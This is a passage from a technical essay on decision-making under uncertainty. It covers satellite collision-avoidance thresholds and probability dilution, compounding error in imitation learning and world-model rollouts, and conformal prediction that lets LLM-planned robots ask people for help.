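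Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, uses a much lower threshold. In a July 2026 filing with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), SpaceX (2026) gives it as a collision risk of 3 in 10 million, with additional criteria based on miss distance. The satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. Older-generation satellites averaged 36 manoeuvres each per year, and newer-generation satellites averaged 46.

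The total was 39% higher than the 148,696 that *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* gives for the previous six months. These counts are a poor measure of how dangerous the orbits are. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX lowered its threshold in the first half of 2025, so earlier and later counts are hard to compare. Nearly all the manoeuvres also turn out to be unnecessary, because at a collision probability of 3 in 10 million, it takes more than three million of them, on average, to prevent one collision.

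Operators of large fleets still have good reason to use such a low threshold. The threshold is a chance constraint on a single encounter, so the total risk grows with the number of encounters. If each of 10,000 satellites has one conjunction a year with a collision probability just under 1 in 10,000 and does not manoeuvre, the operator should expect about one collision a year. With Starlink's threshold, the operator should expect about one every 330 years.

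Operators automate collision avoidance to different degrees. In *Reply To*, a post on the British Astronomical Association's forum, Privett quotes a SpaceX stock-market filing that describes more than 1,000 "automated" avoidance manoeuvres a day in 2025. The counts SpaceX gave the FCC for the year to November 2025 average about 800 a day. NASA relies more on people. According to *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, NASA's system alerts an analyst when new tracking data arrive, and the analyst can recompute the orbit by hand.

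When both satellites can move, automation adds a risk because two uncoordinated manoeuvres could put them on a collision course. NASA therefore wants satellites that plan their own manoeuvres to announce them early enough for screening, which can take up to 16 hours, and to stop if commanded from the ground. SpaceX often agrees with other operators that their satellite will manoeuvre early and the Starlink satellite will manoeuvre shortly before the encounter if the risk remains.

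### How poor data lowers the computed risk

Suppose two objects have a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated miss distance of 200 m. The table gives the computed collision probability for three levels of uncertainty. The last column gives the chance that a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would trigger a manoeuvre if the objects were actually heading for a direct hit.

| Standard deviation | Computed collision probability | Manoeuvre at 1 in 10,000? | Share of direct hits the threshold would catch |
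|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 7 in a million | No | 99.5% |
| 141 m | 9 in ten thousand | Yes | 96% |
| 1,000 m | 5 in a hundred thousand | No | 0% |

With a standard deviation of 50 m, a collision would require an error of four standard deviations, so the probability is low because the position is well known. At 141 m, a 200 m error is ordinary and the probability is higher. At 1,000 m, the data are consistent with a collision, but also with a miss by 500 m or 2 km in any direction. The probability is spread over such a large area that very little of it lies within 10 m of the collision point. This fall in collision probability as uncertainty grows is called probability dilution, and it begins when σ exceeds d/√2, which is 141 m here.

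In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) compare a dilution region event to two cars in a large car park. If all you know is that both cars are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not side by side, but you have no evidence that they are far apart.

The last column uses a formula that Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, take from earlier work. If the objects are on course for a direct hit, tracking errors still scatter the estimated miss distance around zero. For a threshold T and a circular belief, the chance that the computed probability exceeds T is:

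share caught = 1 − 2Tσ² / R², or zero if this is negative

In this example, the share of direct hits that would trigger a manoeuvre falls to zero at a standard deviation of 707 m. Above that, even an estimated miss distance of zero gives a collision probability below the 1 in 10,000 threshold. Starlink's threshold would trigger a manoeuvre for 99.4% of direct hits at a standard deviation of 1,000 m.

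Morris and colleagues averaged the formula over real satellites' conjunction records from 2021 to 2024, taken one day before closest approach. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would catch 71% of direct hits by tracked objects on NASA's Terra satellite, 70% on the weather satellite NOAA 20, and only 39% on the Fermi space telescope.

Early in a conjunction, the computed collision probability is often low because the objects' predicted positions are so uncertain. As closest approach nears and that uncertainty shrinks, the probability rises to a peak and then usually drops sharply. A low probability a week ahead is therefore weak evidence of safety.

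### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that probability dilution comes from a general problem with using probabilities to describe ignorance. The two satellites either are or aren't on a collision course, and only the tracking errors are random. Balch and colleagues therefore hold the true state fixed, imagine collecting the tracking data repeatedly, and ask how often the resulting belief would assign high probability to a false conclusion.

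Their theorem covers any belief in the form of an ordinary continuous probability distribution with a finite peak. Choose any true state, any small number α, and any probability p below 1. There is then always a false statement A for which:

P(the belief gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ p

The proof uses a region around the true state small enough that its probability under the belief almost never exceeds α. The claim that the true state is outside this region is false, but its probability is almost always at least 1 − α.

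The false confidence theorem proves that some false statements will reliably be assigned a high probability, but it doesn't show that those statements matter in practice. A navigator who only needs to know whether a ship is in the right harbour is not harmed by a confident error about which square millimetre it is in. Balch and colleagues accept that users have to check case by case whether the affected statements matter. They do matter for satellites, because the collision region is only metres wide and the estimated relative position is often uncertain by hundreds of metres. If the standard deviation of that estimate is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the computed probability of a miss is at least 99.5%, even if they are about to collide.

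The theorem holds the true state fixed and varies the data, whereas an operator has one set of data and doesn't know the true state. It therefore doesn't show that the computed probabilities are wrong on average. In the car park example, "the cars are not side by side" is false whenever they are neighbours, but it is still a sensible bet. Balch and colleagues conclude that "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong", which goes further than their proof supports. A Bayesian can accept the theorem and still regard 5 in a hundred thousand as the correct probability for the third case in the table.

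They propose a stricter standard, the Martin–Liu validity criterion, which requires that the probability of a method assigning a confidence of 1 − α or more to a false statement be at most α. Confidence regions meet this standard. An operator would draw an ellipsoid around each satellite's estimated position and manoeuvre whenever the ellipsoids overlap. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, at most 0.227% of collisions would go undetected. This guarantee holds however imprecise the tracking is, as long as the covariances are correct.

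### The case for keeping the threshold

Defenders of the threshold have in mind the collision rate over many conjunctions. Suppose a satellite has a million conjunctions, with true miss positions spread evenly over a disc of radius 10 km. If the combined radius of the two objects is 10 m, one of the million conjunctions will be a collision on average.

| Standard deviation | Threshold | Manoeuvres per million conjunctions | Share of direct hits prevented |
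|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1 in 10,000 | 265 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 m | 3 in 10 million | 102,000 | 99.4% |

In each of the three rows, the computed probabilities are calibrated and add up to about one, the expected number of collisions without manoeuvres. With poor tracking, the operator knows that one collision is likely but can't tell which conjunction will lead to it, and preventing it takes about 400 times as many manoeuvres as with good tracking. If each manoeuvre has a significant downside, ignoring the diluted conjunctions can be reasonable.

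This defence assumes that miss positions are evenly spread. Morris and colleagues show that the standard calculation already makes this assumption through a uniform prior, which treats every miss position as equally likely before any tracking. They consider the prior a reasonable description of ignorance but doubt that it reflects how often each position actually occurs. For two satellites, they compared the combined collision probabilities with estimates from a model of how much debris crosses their orbits. The two estimates were about equal for NOAA 20, but for ICESat-2 the computed collision probabilities gave a much higher total. Dilution would lead many people to expect the opposite. However, the debris model may also be wrong, and real collisions are too rare to show which estimate is more accurate.

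Hejduk and colleagues give a more practical defence. They would leave a satellite alone unless clear evidence supports a manoeuvre, because a thruster can stick and manoeuvring interrupts the mission. They also point out that about 500,000 pieces of debris are at least 1 cm across, large enough to destroy most satellites, while the catalogue held only about 22,000 objects in 2019. Operators already accept the risk from the uncatalogued 95%, and on this view a poorly tracked object adds little to it.

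The comparison with untracked debris isn't a strong argument. An operator can do nothing about a fragment that no radar has seen, but can often get more data on a tracked one. The decision to act should depend on what acting requires and how much risk it removes, whatever the size of the unavoidable risk. Hejduk and colleagues themselves label a low probability from poor data "No Conclusion" rather than "Safe". Their recommendation to treat it like any other low probability when deciding whether to manoeuvre is therefore a policy for acting when the risk is poorly known.

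### What the proposed repairs cost

One remedy for dilution is to replace the diluted probability with the highest one that a smaller covariance could give. Salvatore Alfano's method shrinks the covariance until the probability peaks, keeping the covariance's shape and the estimated miss distance the same. In the example with a standard deviation of 1,000 m, this raises the probability from 5 in 100,000 to 90 in 100,000, so the satellite would manoeuvre. Satcat's *Pc Dilution* describes a commercial service that reports this maximum next to the ordinary probability. *CA Risk Assessment Approaches* (Hejduk and Snow, 2018) attributes a related approach, which rescales the covariances, to the French space agency.

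For a circular belief, the peak is R²/(e × d²), where e is about 2.718. It depends only on the estimated miss distance, so in the diluted region Alfano's method amounts to a fixed distance limit, which is 607 m for a threshold of 1 in 10,000. This limit helps only a little. With a standard deviation of 1,000 m, two objects on course for a direct hit have an average estimated miss distance of about 1,250 m, and the method would catch only 17% of these cases. More tracking usually changes the estimated miss distance as well as the covariance, so the peak isn't a true maximum.

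Before covariances were available, operators decided whether to manoeuvre by comparing the predicted miss distance with a fixed limit. A fixed limit ignores the uncertainty in the prediction, so it treats a 200 m miss the same whether the standard deviation is 20 m, which is safe, or 200 m, which is worrying. NASA's limit is the combined radius of the two objects, which is so short that it seldom affects the decision, because a predicted miss that close normally gives a high collision probability anyway.

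A statistical test on the miss distance takes the uncertainty into account. Morris and colleagues describe a version that assumes a direct hit and calculates how often tracking errors would produce an estimated miss distance at least as large as the observed one. For a circular belief, the answer is exp(−d²/2σ²). The three cases in the first table give 0.0003, 0.37 and 0.98, so the test distinguishes the well-tracked miss from the poorly tracked one, which the collision probability does not. A satellite that manoeuvres whenever the result is above 0.1 would do so for 90% of direct hits at any level of uncertainty. But with a standard deviation of 1,000 m, it would also manoeuvre whenever the estimated miss distance was within about 2.1 km. A cutoff of 0.0001 would cover 99.99% of direct hits and require about eight times as many manoeuvres as NASA's current threshold.

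Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, used NASA records from October 2018 to December 2023 to count how often some of these rules would have called for action. The table gives events per satellite per year, one day before closest approach. For the last row, they used a single ellipse for the combined uncertainty instead of two separate ellipsoids.

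| Rule | Orbits at 600–800 km | Orbits at 350–500 km |
|---|---|---|
| Computed probability above 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| Extra events where only the maximum probability is above it | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Three-standard-deviation ellipse reaches the collision circle | 78 | 247 |

The ellipse rule would need a manoeuvre every few days, which most missions couldn't sustain. The maximum-probability rule needs far fewer. In 2019, Hejduk and colleagues warned that it would become untenable once a new radar greatly enlarged the catalogue, but according to the later paper, operators could probably absorb the increase. One extra manoeuvre a year seems acceptable at the higher altitudes, even though the rule catches only some of the missed cases.

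### Small obstacles and long walls

Dilution can affect any planner that avoids small obstacles. Balch and colleagues trace it to the limited size of the region that counts as failure, so it can't happen with a long straight wall. If a robot plans to pass 0.5 m from a wall, the chance that it is on the wrong side is 0.6% when its position has a standard deviation of 0.2 m and 31% when the standard deviation is 1 m, and it keeps rising towards 50% as the uncertainty grows. The p-Sulu planner treats each obstacle as a wall on one side of the vehicle, so it isn't subject to dilution. If a drone computes its chance of hitting a thin pole, a worse position sensor may lower the computed risk.

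To test whether its risk limit can reject any plan, a planner can keep its current covariance, move the estimated position to the centre of the obstacle, and recompute the risk. If the risk is still below the limit, every plan would pass, so passing is no evidence of safety.

The check works only if the covariance is right. SpaceX complains that some operators publish covariances that are too optimistic, as an overconfident filter's are. Suppose the true standard deviation in the first table is 141 m but the operator states 50 m. The computed probability is then about 140 times too low, and the threshold catches 48% of direct hits instead of 96%. Operators can find such errors by comparing past predictions with where the satellites went.

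When a planner has poor data, another measurement is usually more useful than an immediate manoeuvre. NASA's handbook warns that a manoeuvre based on unreliable orbit data can make a conjunction more dangerous. It generally advises against acting on an orbit projected forward for longer than the tracking period it is based on. A satellite operator can instead request more tracking, and a drone can slow down until its position estimate improves.

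## Learned controllers that drift away from their training data

The planners in the earlier sections rely on equations that engineers wrote down, but engineers can also train a controller on examples. In imitation learning, an expert performs a task many times, and a program learns to predict the expert's action from the sensor readings. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats this as an ordinary prediction problem, like labelling photographs, where a mistake on one input doesn't affect the next. But when a controller drives a car, a wrong turn of the wheel changes what the camera records afterwards, and the controller may then have to act in situations that its training data don't cover. Researchers call a mismatch between training and use a distribution shift, and here the controller's own mistakes cause it.

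### A kart that falls off the track

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard demonstration, in which a controller learns to steer in the video game Super Tux Kart from correct steering supplied by a human expert. The track floats in space, and if the kart falls off, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. The kart moves at a fixed speed. Five times a second, the controller sets the steering using a weighted sum of the pixels' colour values in a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels.

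With behaviour cloning, the controller did not improve as the human drove more laps. Most of the laps were very similar, so they contained almost no examples of how to recover from a mistake. The demonstrations had a similar gap in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learned controller often got stuck right up against an obstacle because the demonstrations never included that situation.

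### Where the quadratic bound comes from

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the controller disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in the demonstrations. Until its first disagreement, the controller has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation where ε applies. By Boole's inequality, which the p-Sulu planner also uses, the probability that it disagrees at least once is at most Tε. After the first disagreement, ε no longer tells us anything, and in the worst case the controller gets every remaining step wrong, at a cost of at most T. Multiplying the two gives:

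expected extra cost ≤ Tε × T = εT²

A lap of the kart track takes about 1,000 steps. If the controller disagrees with the expert once in 10,000 steps, the bound allows an average of 100 bad steps per lap. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the average would be 0.1. The bound is somewhat loose, since a mistake halfway round can affect only the remaining half of the lap, but Ross and colleagues point to problems where the number of bad steps does grow with the square of T.

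### How DAgger collects its examples

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the program trains a first controller on the recorded situations and actions.
2. That controller drives. For each situation it gets into, the expert gives the steering they would have chosen, but the kart follows the controller.
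3. The program adds these labelled situations to all the earlier ones and trains a new controller on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and at the end the program keeps the controller that does best on validation data.

If an early controller heads for the edge, the next training set therefore contains images of the edge with the right steering attached.

The new bound on the extra cost is uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate in the situations that the controllers themselves reach and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small fixed number and the bound grows linearly with T. With an error rate of one in 10,000 and u equal to 5, the bound is 0.5 bad steps per lap plus the constant. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be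 as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. The guarantee also requires roughly uT rounds of training, and it is only useful if some controller of the chosen type fits the combined data well.

In the kart experiment, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. With SMILe, an earlier method that switches at random between controllers from different rounds, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger helped much less in a handwriting test, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses each predicted letter to help predict the next. It raised the share of characters read correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%. A wrong letter changes only a small part of the next input, so there was less compounding error to remove.

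DAgger requires letting a controller drive while it is still learning and drives badly, which does no harm in a game. On a road, someone would have to be ready to take over. It is also hard for people to say exactly how far they would turn the wheel when they aren't the ones steering.

### When plain imitation is enough

Behaviour cloning can often avoid the quadratic bound that gave researchers a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. One of the bound's two factors of T comes from adding up the error rates of separate steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead bounds the probability that the controller departs from the expert at any point in a demonstration. This probability is the same whether the expert or the controller is in control, because the two behave identically until they first differ. The expert's demonstrations alone are therefore enough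 to keep it low.

The method trains the controller with the logarithmic loss, which developers also use for language models. For each recorded action, the penalty is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the controller gave to that action. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

shortfall in total reward ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of demonstrations, N is the number of candidate controllers, and R is the largest possible total reward. The length of the task affects the bound only by changing R. If the reward is one point for finishing, R is 1 and a longer task is no harder to imitate. If it is one point per step, R equals the number of steps, T, and the bound grows linearly with T. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ at 5%, the shortfall is at most 14% of R for a task of any length.

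The linear bound requires that one of the candidate controllers match the expert exactly and that the controller use the same parameters at every step. Quadratic growth returns if the controller has separate parameters for each step and rewards come at every step. It also returns, in the worst case, if the expert acts partly at random. When the conditions hold, Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the linear bound in general, even if it can query the expert during training, as DAgger does.

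The kart experiment almost certainly did not meet the first condition, since a weighted sum of pixel colours can't reproduce how a human drives. That would help explain why extra laps made no difference. In tests that were closer to the theory, with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall once the rewards were put on the same scale.

Wrong labels can also bring back a penalty for longer tasks. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) constructs an example in which the expert always picks the same one of two actions and the controller occasionally picks the other. The noise in the expert's feedback looks just like the controller's mistakes, so the mistakes are hard to remove through training.

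### Exponential growth in stable systems

A controller can copy an expert exactly when choosing between left and right, but hardly ever when choosing a steering angle. If the expert steers at 0.3100 and the controller at 0.3101, that counts as a disagreement. The probability of disagreeing at some point is then practically 1, so the bound from the logarithmic loss gives no useful guarantee. The controller's performance depends instead on whether small errors stay small.

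A learned controller's small errors on its training data can become large errors in use, even in a stable system. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study systems where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. They prove that for some of these systems, the error in use exceeds the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05^T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a cap. The value of 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

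The proof uses pairs of systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. In a simplified version, two vehicles drift back to the middle of their lane without any steering, keeping 60% of any offset at each step. In the first vehicle, the expert steers against the offset and removes a further 50 percentage points, which leaves 10%. The second vehicle has its steering reversed, so its expert turns the wheel the other way and gets the same result. A controller that copies the first expert but drives the second vehicle adds the 50 points instead of removing them, so each step leaves 110% of the previous offset. This is the unstable growth described in the first section. If the experts never leave the middle of the lane, their demonstrations are identical.

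In this version, a controller could stay safe by doing nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues chose their systems so that doing nothing would imitate the expert poorly. They also tested several learned controllers on a system designed to be difficult. Doing nothing led to larger errors than the learned controllers at first, but eventually to smaller errors than any of them.

The result holds for controllers that respond smoothly to the present state alone, with any randomness independent of that state, when the learner lacks an accurate model of how the system responds. With such a model, the learner could reject any controller that made the system unstable. If the system may be unstable without control, error can grow exponentially under any controller trained only on ordinary demonstrations. But behaviour cloning works again if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's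 usual path.

These are statements about the worst case. The walking robot in the tests by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, and its errors did not grow with the length of the task. The bounds differ mainly because of what they assume:

| Training method | Main assumptions | Growth of the total error in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, errors counted per step | None about the system | T² |
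| DAgger | Expert labels the controller's own situations and can recover within a few steps | T |
| Behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss | A candidate copies a consistent expert exactly, with the same parameters at every step | T, or none if the total reward is fixed |
| Any method that produces a smooth controller without memory | Continuous actions, stable but unknown system | Exponential, up to a cap |

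Some robot controllers round continuous actions to a finite list so they can use the same kind of network as a language model. Rounding makes exact copying possible again but adds an error at every step, and these errors could themselves compound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) proves that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the controller meets a smoothness condition.

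### Committing to several actions at once

Many robot controllers now output a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out without reading the sensors in between. Measuring and correcting often, as is usually advised, helps only if the corrections are in the right direction.

In the reversed-steering example, suppose the controller uses its wrong model of the vehicle to predict the next four offsets and commits to the four matching steering commands. It predicts that the offset will shrink to 10% of its starting value, then 1%, and so on, so its commands quickly become tiny. The first command still does harm, raising the offset to 110%, but the vehicle's own tendency to return to the middle then reduces it to 71%, 43% and 26%. Over 20 steps, a controller that reacts at every step makes the offset 6.7 times as large, while one that commits to four actions at a time shrinks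 it to about 0.1%.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove this in general for systems that are stable without feedback. With long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The chunks can be quite short, but the robot has to carry them out, and predicting several actions but using only the first doesn't help. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to whatever position the learned controller outputs. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, with 100 demonstrations, slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate.

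Two papers from August 2026 complicate this explanation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compares chunks with a delayed controller, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an earlier state. The delayed controller performed about as well, so the benefit can't come simply from making fewer decisions. The paper also shows that chunks slow the exponential growth of error but don't always stop it. For smooth systems in general, the error can double at every step without chunks, and with chunks of k actions it can still grow like (k + 1)^(T/k) over T steps. Over 20 steps, the error can therefore grow by a factor of about a million without chunks and 3,125 with chunks of four. This is compatible with the result by Zhang and colleagues, which covers only systems that are stable by themselves.

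*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied how long a robot acts before taking a new observation. Compounding error had a large effect on the best length only with the smallest training set, which had 100 demonstrations. Above 200, adding more data changed little. Whether the expert's actions depended on past events as well as the present state mattered more. Executing actions in chunks, without new observations in between, may therefore help partly because it reproduces behavior that depends on the past, which a controller without memory can't copy.

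### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Action chunks aren't enough for a system that is unstable without feedback, such as a humanoid robot that has to keep its balance, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, but record the actions the expert intended. The disturbances push the machine slightly off course, so the recordings show the expert recovering. They also push it in the directions where the controller's own errors would later grow.

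Some demonstrations must be free of noise. Because real systems are nonlinear, disturbed paths drift away from the normal ones, and a controller trained only on disturbed paths can have an error that no amount of data removes. The theory also assumes that the expert can stabilise the machine and that both respond smoothly.

Unlike DAgger, this method needs the expert only once, before any training. With enough noise, it worked about as well in a simulation of a running robot as methods that return to the expert repeatedly. With a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse, partly because its early controllers performed so badly that the situations they reached were of little use for training later ones. Ross and colleagues had seen a mild form of this problem in Super Mario Bros., where early controllers produced many examples of Mario stuck in one place. Letting the expert take some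 of the actions raised the average distance from 2,980 to 3,030, on stages about 4,200 long.

### Models that predict from their own predictions

Developers can also train a model of the environment, often called a world model, to predict the next state from the present state and an action. A planner can use it to try out actions without moving the robot. To look further ahead, the program feeds each predicted state back into the model, producing a simulated future called a rollout. Any error in one prediction therefore becomes part of the input to the next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, still lists compounding prediction errors among the field's open challenges.

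The usual precaution is to keep rollouts short. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) instead let rollouts continue until the model appears unreliable. To detect this, they train an ensemble of 100 networks on the same recorded data and use the standard deviation of their predictions as the uncertainty signal. The predictions are similar where data are plentiful but spread out where data are scarce, because nothing there forces the networks to agree. In a small test with two slot machines, one of which never appeared in the data, the signal was about ten times as large for the missing machine as for the other.

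A rollout ends when the disagreement exceeds a threshold set at a chosen percentile of the disagreement on the recorded data. The table gives results for 12 simulated walking, hopping and running tasks, and the number of near-zero scores among 28 datasets of several kinds.

| Threshold for ending a rollout | Average score on 12 tasks | Datasets with a near-zero score, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16 |
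| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 6 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 0 |
| Largest value in the data | 80.1 | 0 |

The loosest threshold did best. When a rollout ends early, the program has to estimate the value of the remaining steps, and these estimates tended to be far too high. With the loosest threshold, a quarter of the rollouts typically reached 64 to 512 steps or more, while the strictest cut most off within about 10. The best rival method, which penalises unfamiliar actions, averaged 83.6 on the same 12 tasks.

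Rollouts this long also depend on layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a fixed overall size. In this model it limits how much the predicted state can change in one step, so the total change over T steps is at most T times that limit. Ni and colleagues tested models trained on six datasets, using recordings from three sources for each dataset. They replayed the recorded actions in the model, with no threshold to stop the rollouts, and compared the predicted states with the real ones.

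Without layer normalisation, the errors in the worst 5% of rollouts exploded in 16 of the 18 combinations, and the median error exploded in 12. With layer normalisation, a small change to the network, neither exploded in any combination. But limiting how far a prediction can move does not guarantee that it is accurate, since a robot's predicted position can be plausible and still be wrong.

### Can ensemble disagreement support a risk bound?

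Disagreement probably can't support a risk bound without further evidence, because a risk bound needs a probability of failure and disagreement only measures spread. It would be useful if it reliably rose with error, but the rank correlation between the two was below 0.6 in 5 of the 18 combinations. Ni and colleagues reply that their method needs only a yes-or-no cutoff, and that the one they used reliably separated off the severe errors. That is a fair defence of their use of the signal, where an undetected error puts some bad data into the training set, but on a real robot the same error could cause a crash.

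More seriously, the networks in an ensemble can make nearly the same prediction and all be wrong. Suppose engineers train 100 networks on drives across dry floors, where each command moves the robot 1 m, and the robot then crosses a wet floor where its wheels slip by 5%. If no sensor registers the water, the inputs resemble the training data and the networks' predictions stay close together. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 cm per move, and each network is consistently a little high or low, then after 100 moves the predicted positions have a mean of 100 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, but the robot is at 95 m. Adding 900 networks trained on the same drives would not correct this error. The Kalman filter in the first section gave the same mean and standard deviation for the slipping robot that hit the ledge.

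Even if the 100 networks in an ensemble were independent samples of what the world might be like, and a plan failed in none of them, the calculation used earlier for sampled futures would show only that the plan's risk is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Running each network many times with different random disturbances wouldn't tighten this bound, because the uncertainty is about which network is right. Searching for the best plan would also favour plans whose dangers the networks fail to predict, as it did with sampled futures.

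Disagreement is still useful as a reason to slow down, measure again or hand over to a person. To attach a probability to it, engineers have to compare it with failures in the real system. They could, for example, keep the controller and the threshold unchanged and run the whole task repeatedly. As with sampled futures, 299 runs without a failure would support a 1% limit for conditions like those of the test. They would have to repeat the test after retraining the controller, because a new controller steers the robot into situations that the old runs didn't cover.

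## Robots that ask for help when a language model is unsure

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that takes any score of how well a model does, such as ensemble disagreement, and checks it on cases with known answers. It then produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for robots that use a large language model to plan their actions. In the paper's system, KnowNo, the robot asks a person whenever the set contains more than one action.

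Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo prompts the language model to write four different next actions, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth option, E, for an action not on the list. It then prompts the model to choose one and reads the probability the model gives each letter. KnowNo scores letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

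Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to cut the five options to a shortlist. If only one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right action from the shortlist, or stops the robot if the right action isn't there.

### Conformal prediction with 99 known cases

The nonconformity score measures how badly the model did in a case. In KnowNo, it is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. Engineers collect 99 cases, label the correct action in each, and compute the scores. For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

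To see why, add a new case whose correct action nobody has labelled yet. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, so that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of taking one of the first 90 places, and then it is no larger than the threshold. With n known cases and an error rate of ε, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up, and:

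P(the correct action is on the shortlist) ≥ 1 − ε

If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the shortlist contains every action with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model gives 0.5 to the plastic bowl and 0.4 to the metal one, both are on the shortlist, so the robot asks for help. If the model gives them 0.85 and 0.1, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. A worse model gets higher scores on the known cases, which raises the threshold and lengthens the shortlists. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. With a target of 85%, its plans were still correct 87% of the time. However, it needed help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

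An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 known cases, and a rate of one in 10,000, the collision risk at which operators usually move a satellite, requires at least 9,999. With fewer cases, k is larger than n, so the shortlist has to include every option.

### One guarantee for a task with many steps

If a robot makes ten decisions and each shortlist independently has a 90% chance of containing the correct action, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. By Boole's inequality, an error rate of 1% per step would guarantee at least a 90% chance. But with 99 calibration cases, the threshold for a 1% error rate is the largest score, so one unusual case would determine how often the robot asks for help.

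KnowNo gives each task a single score, which is one minus the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 in a three-step task, the score would be 0.6. If the 90th smallest score among 99 such tasks is 0.7, the shortlist at each step contains every action with a probability of at least 0.3. In 90% of new tasks, every correct action will have a probability of at least 0.3, so the shortlist at every step will include the correct action.

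Exchangeability holds until the robot's first mistake, even though its earlier actions affect the situations it meets later. The known tasks record what happens after correct actions, so, as with behaviour cloning, they cover the robot's situation up to that mistake. The robot can't make a mistake until a shortlist leaves out the correct action, and by then the task already counts as a failure.

Robots still need more help on longer tasks. The lowest probability in a task tends to fall as the number of steps grows, so the shortlists get longer at every step.

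### Success and help rates

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with other methods in simulation, where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls on a table. The instructions were vague about an object's name, the number of objects or where to put them. The target was 85% success, and each method had 200 trials for each kind of vagueness. KnowNo came closest to the target overall.

The main alternative, Simple Set, assumes the model's probabilities are accurate. It adds actions to the shortlist, from most to least likely, until their probabilities sum to the target. At some success rates, KnowNo needed as much as 24% less help than Simple Set, with the largest reductions on the vaguest instructions. Another method ran the model 20 times with different example prompts and counted how often it chose each action. It also did well at looser targets, but in some cases the model never chose the correct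 action, so the method gave that action a probability of zero.

The researchers then tested two real robots. One sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the model's prompt. The other worked in an office kitchen on tasks such as throwing away whichever of two items was rotten. To compare help rates fairly, the researchers adjusted Simple Set's target until its plans were correct about as often as KnowNo's.

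| Robot and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | None | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | None | 62% | 51% | 0% |

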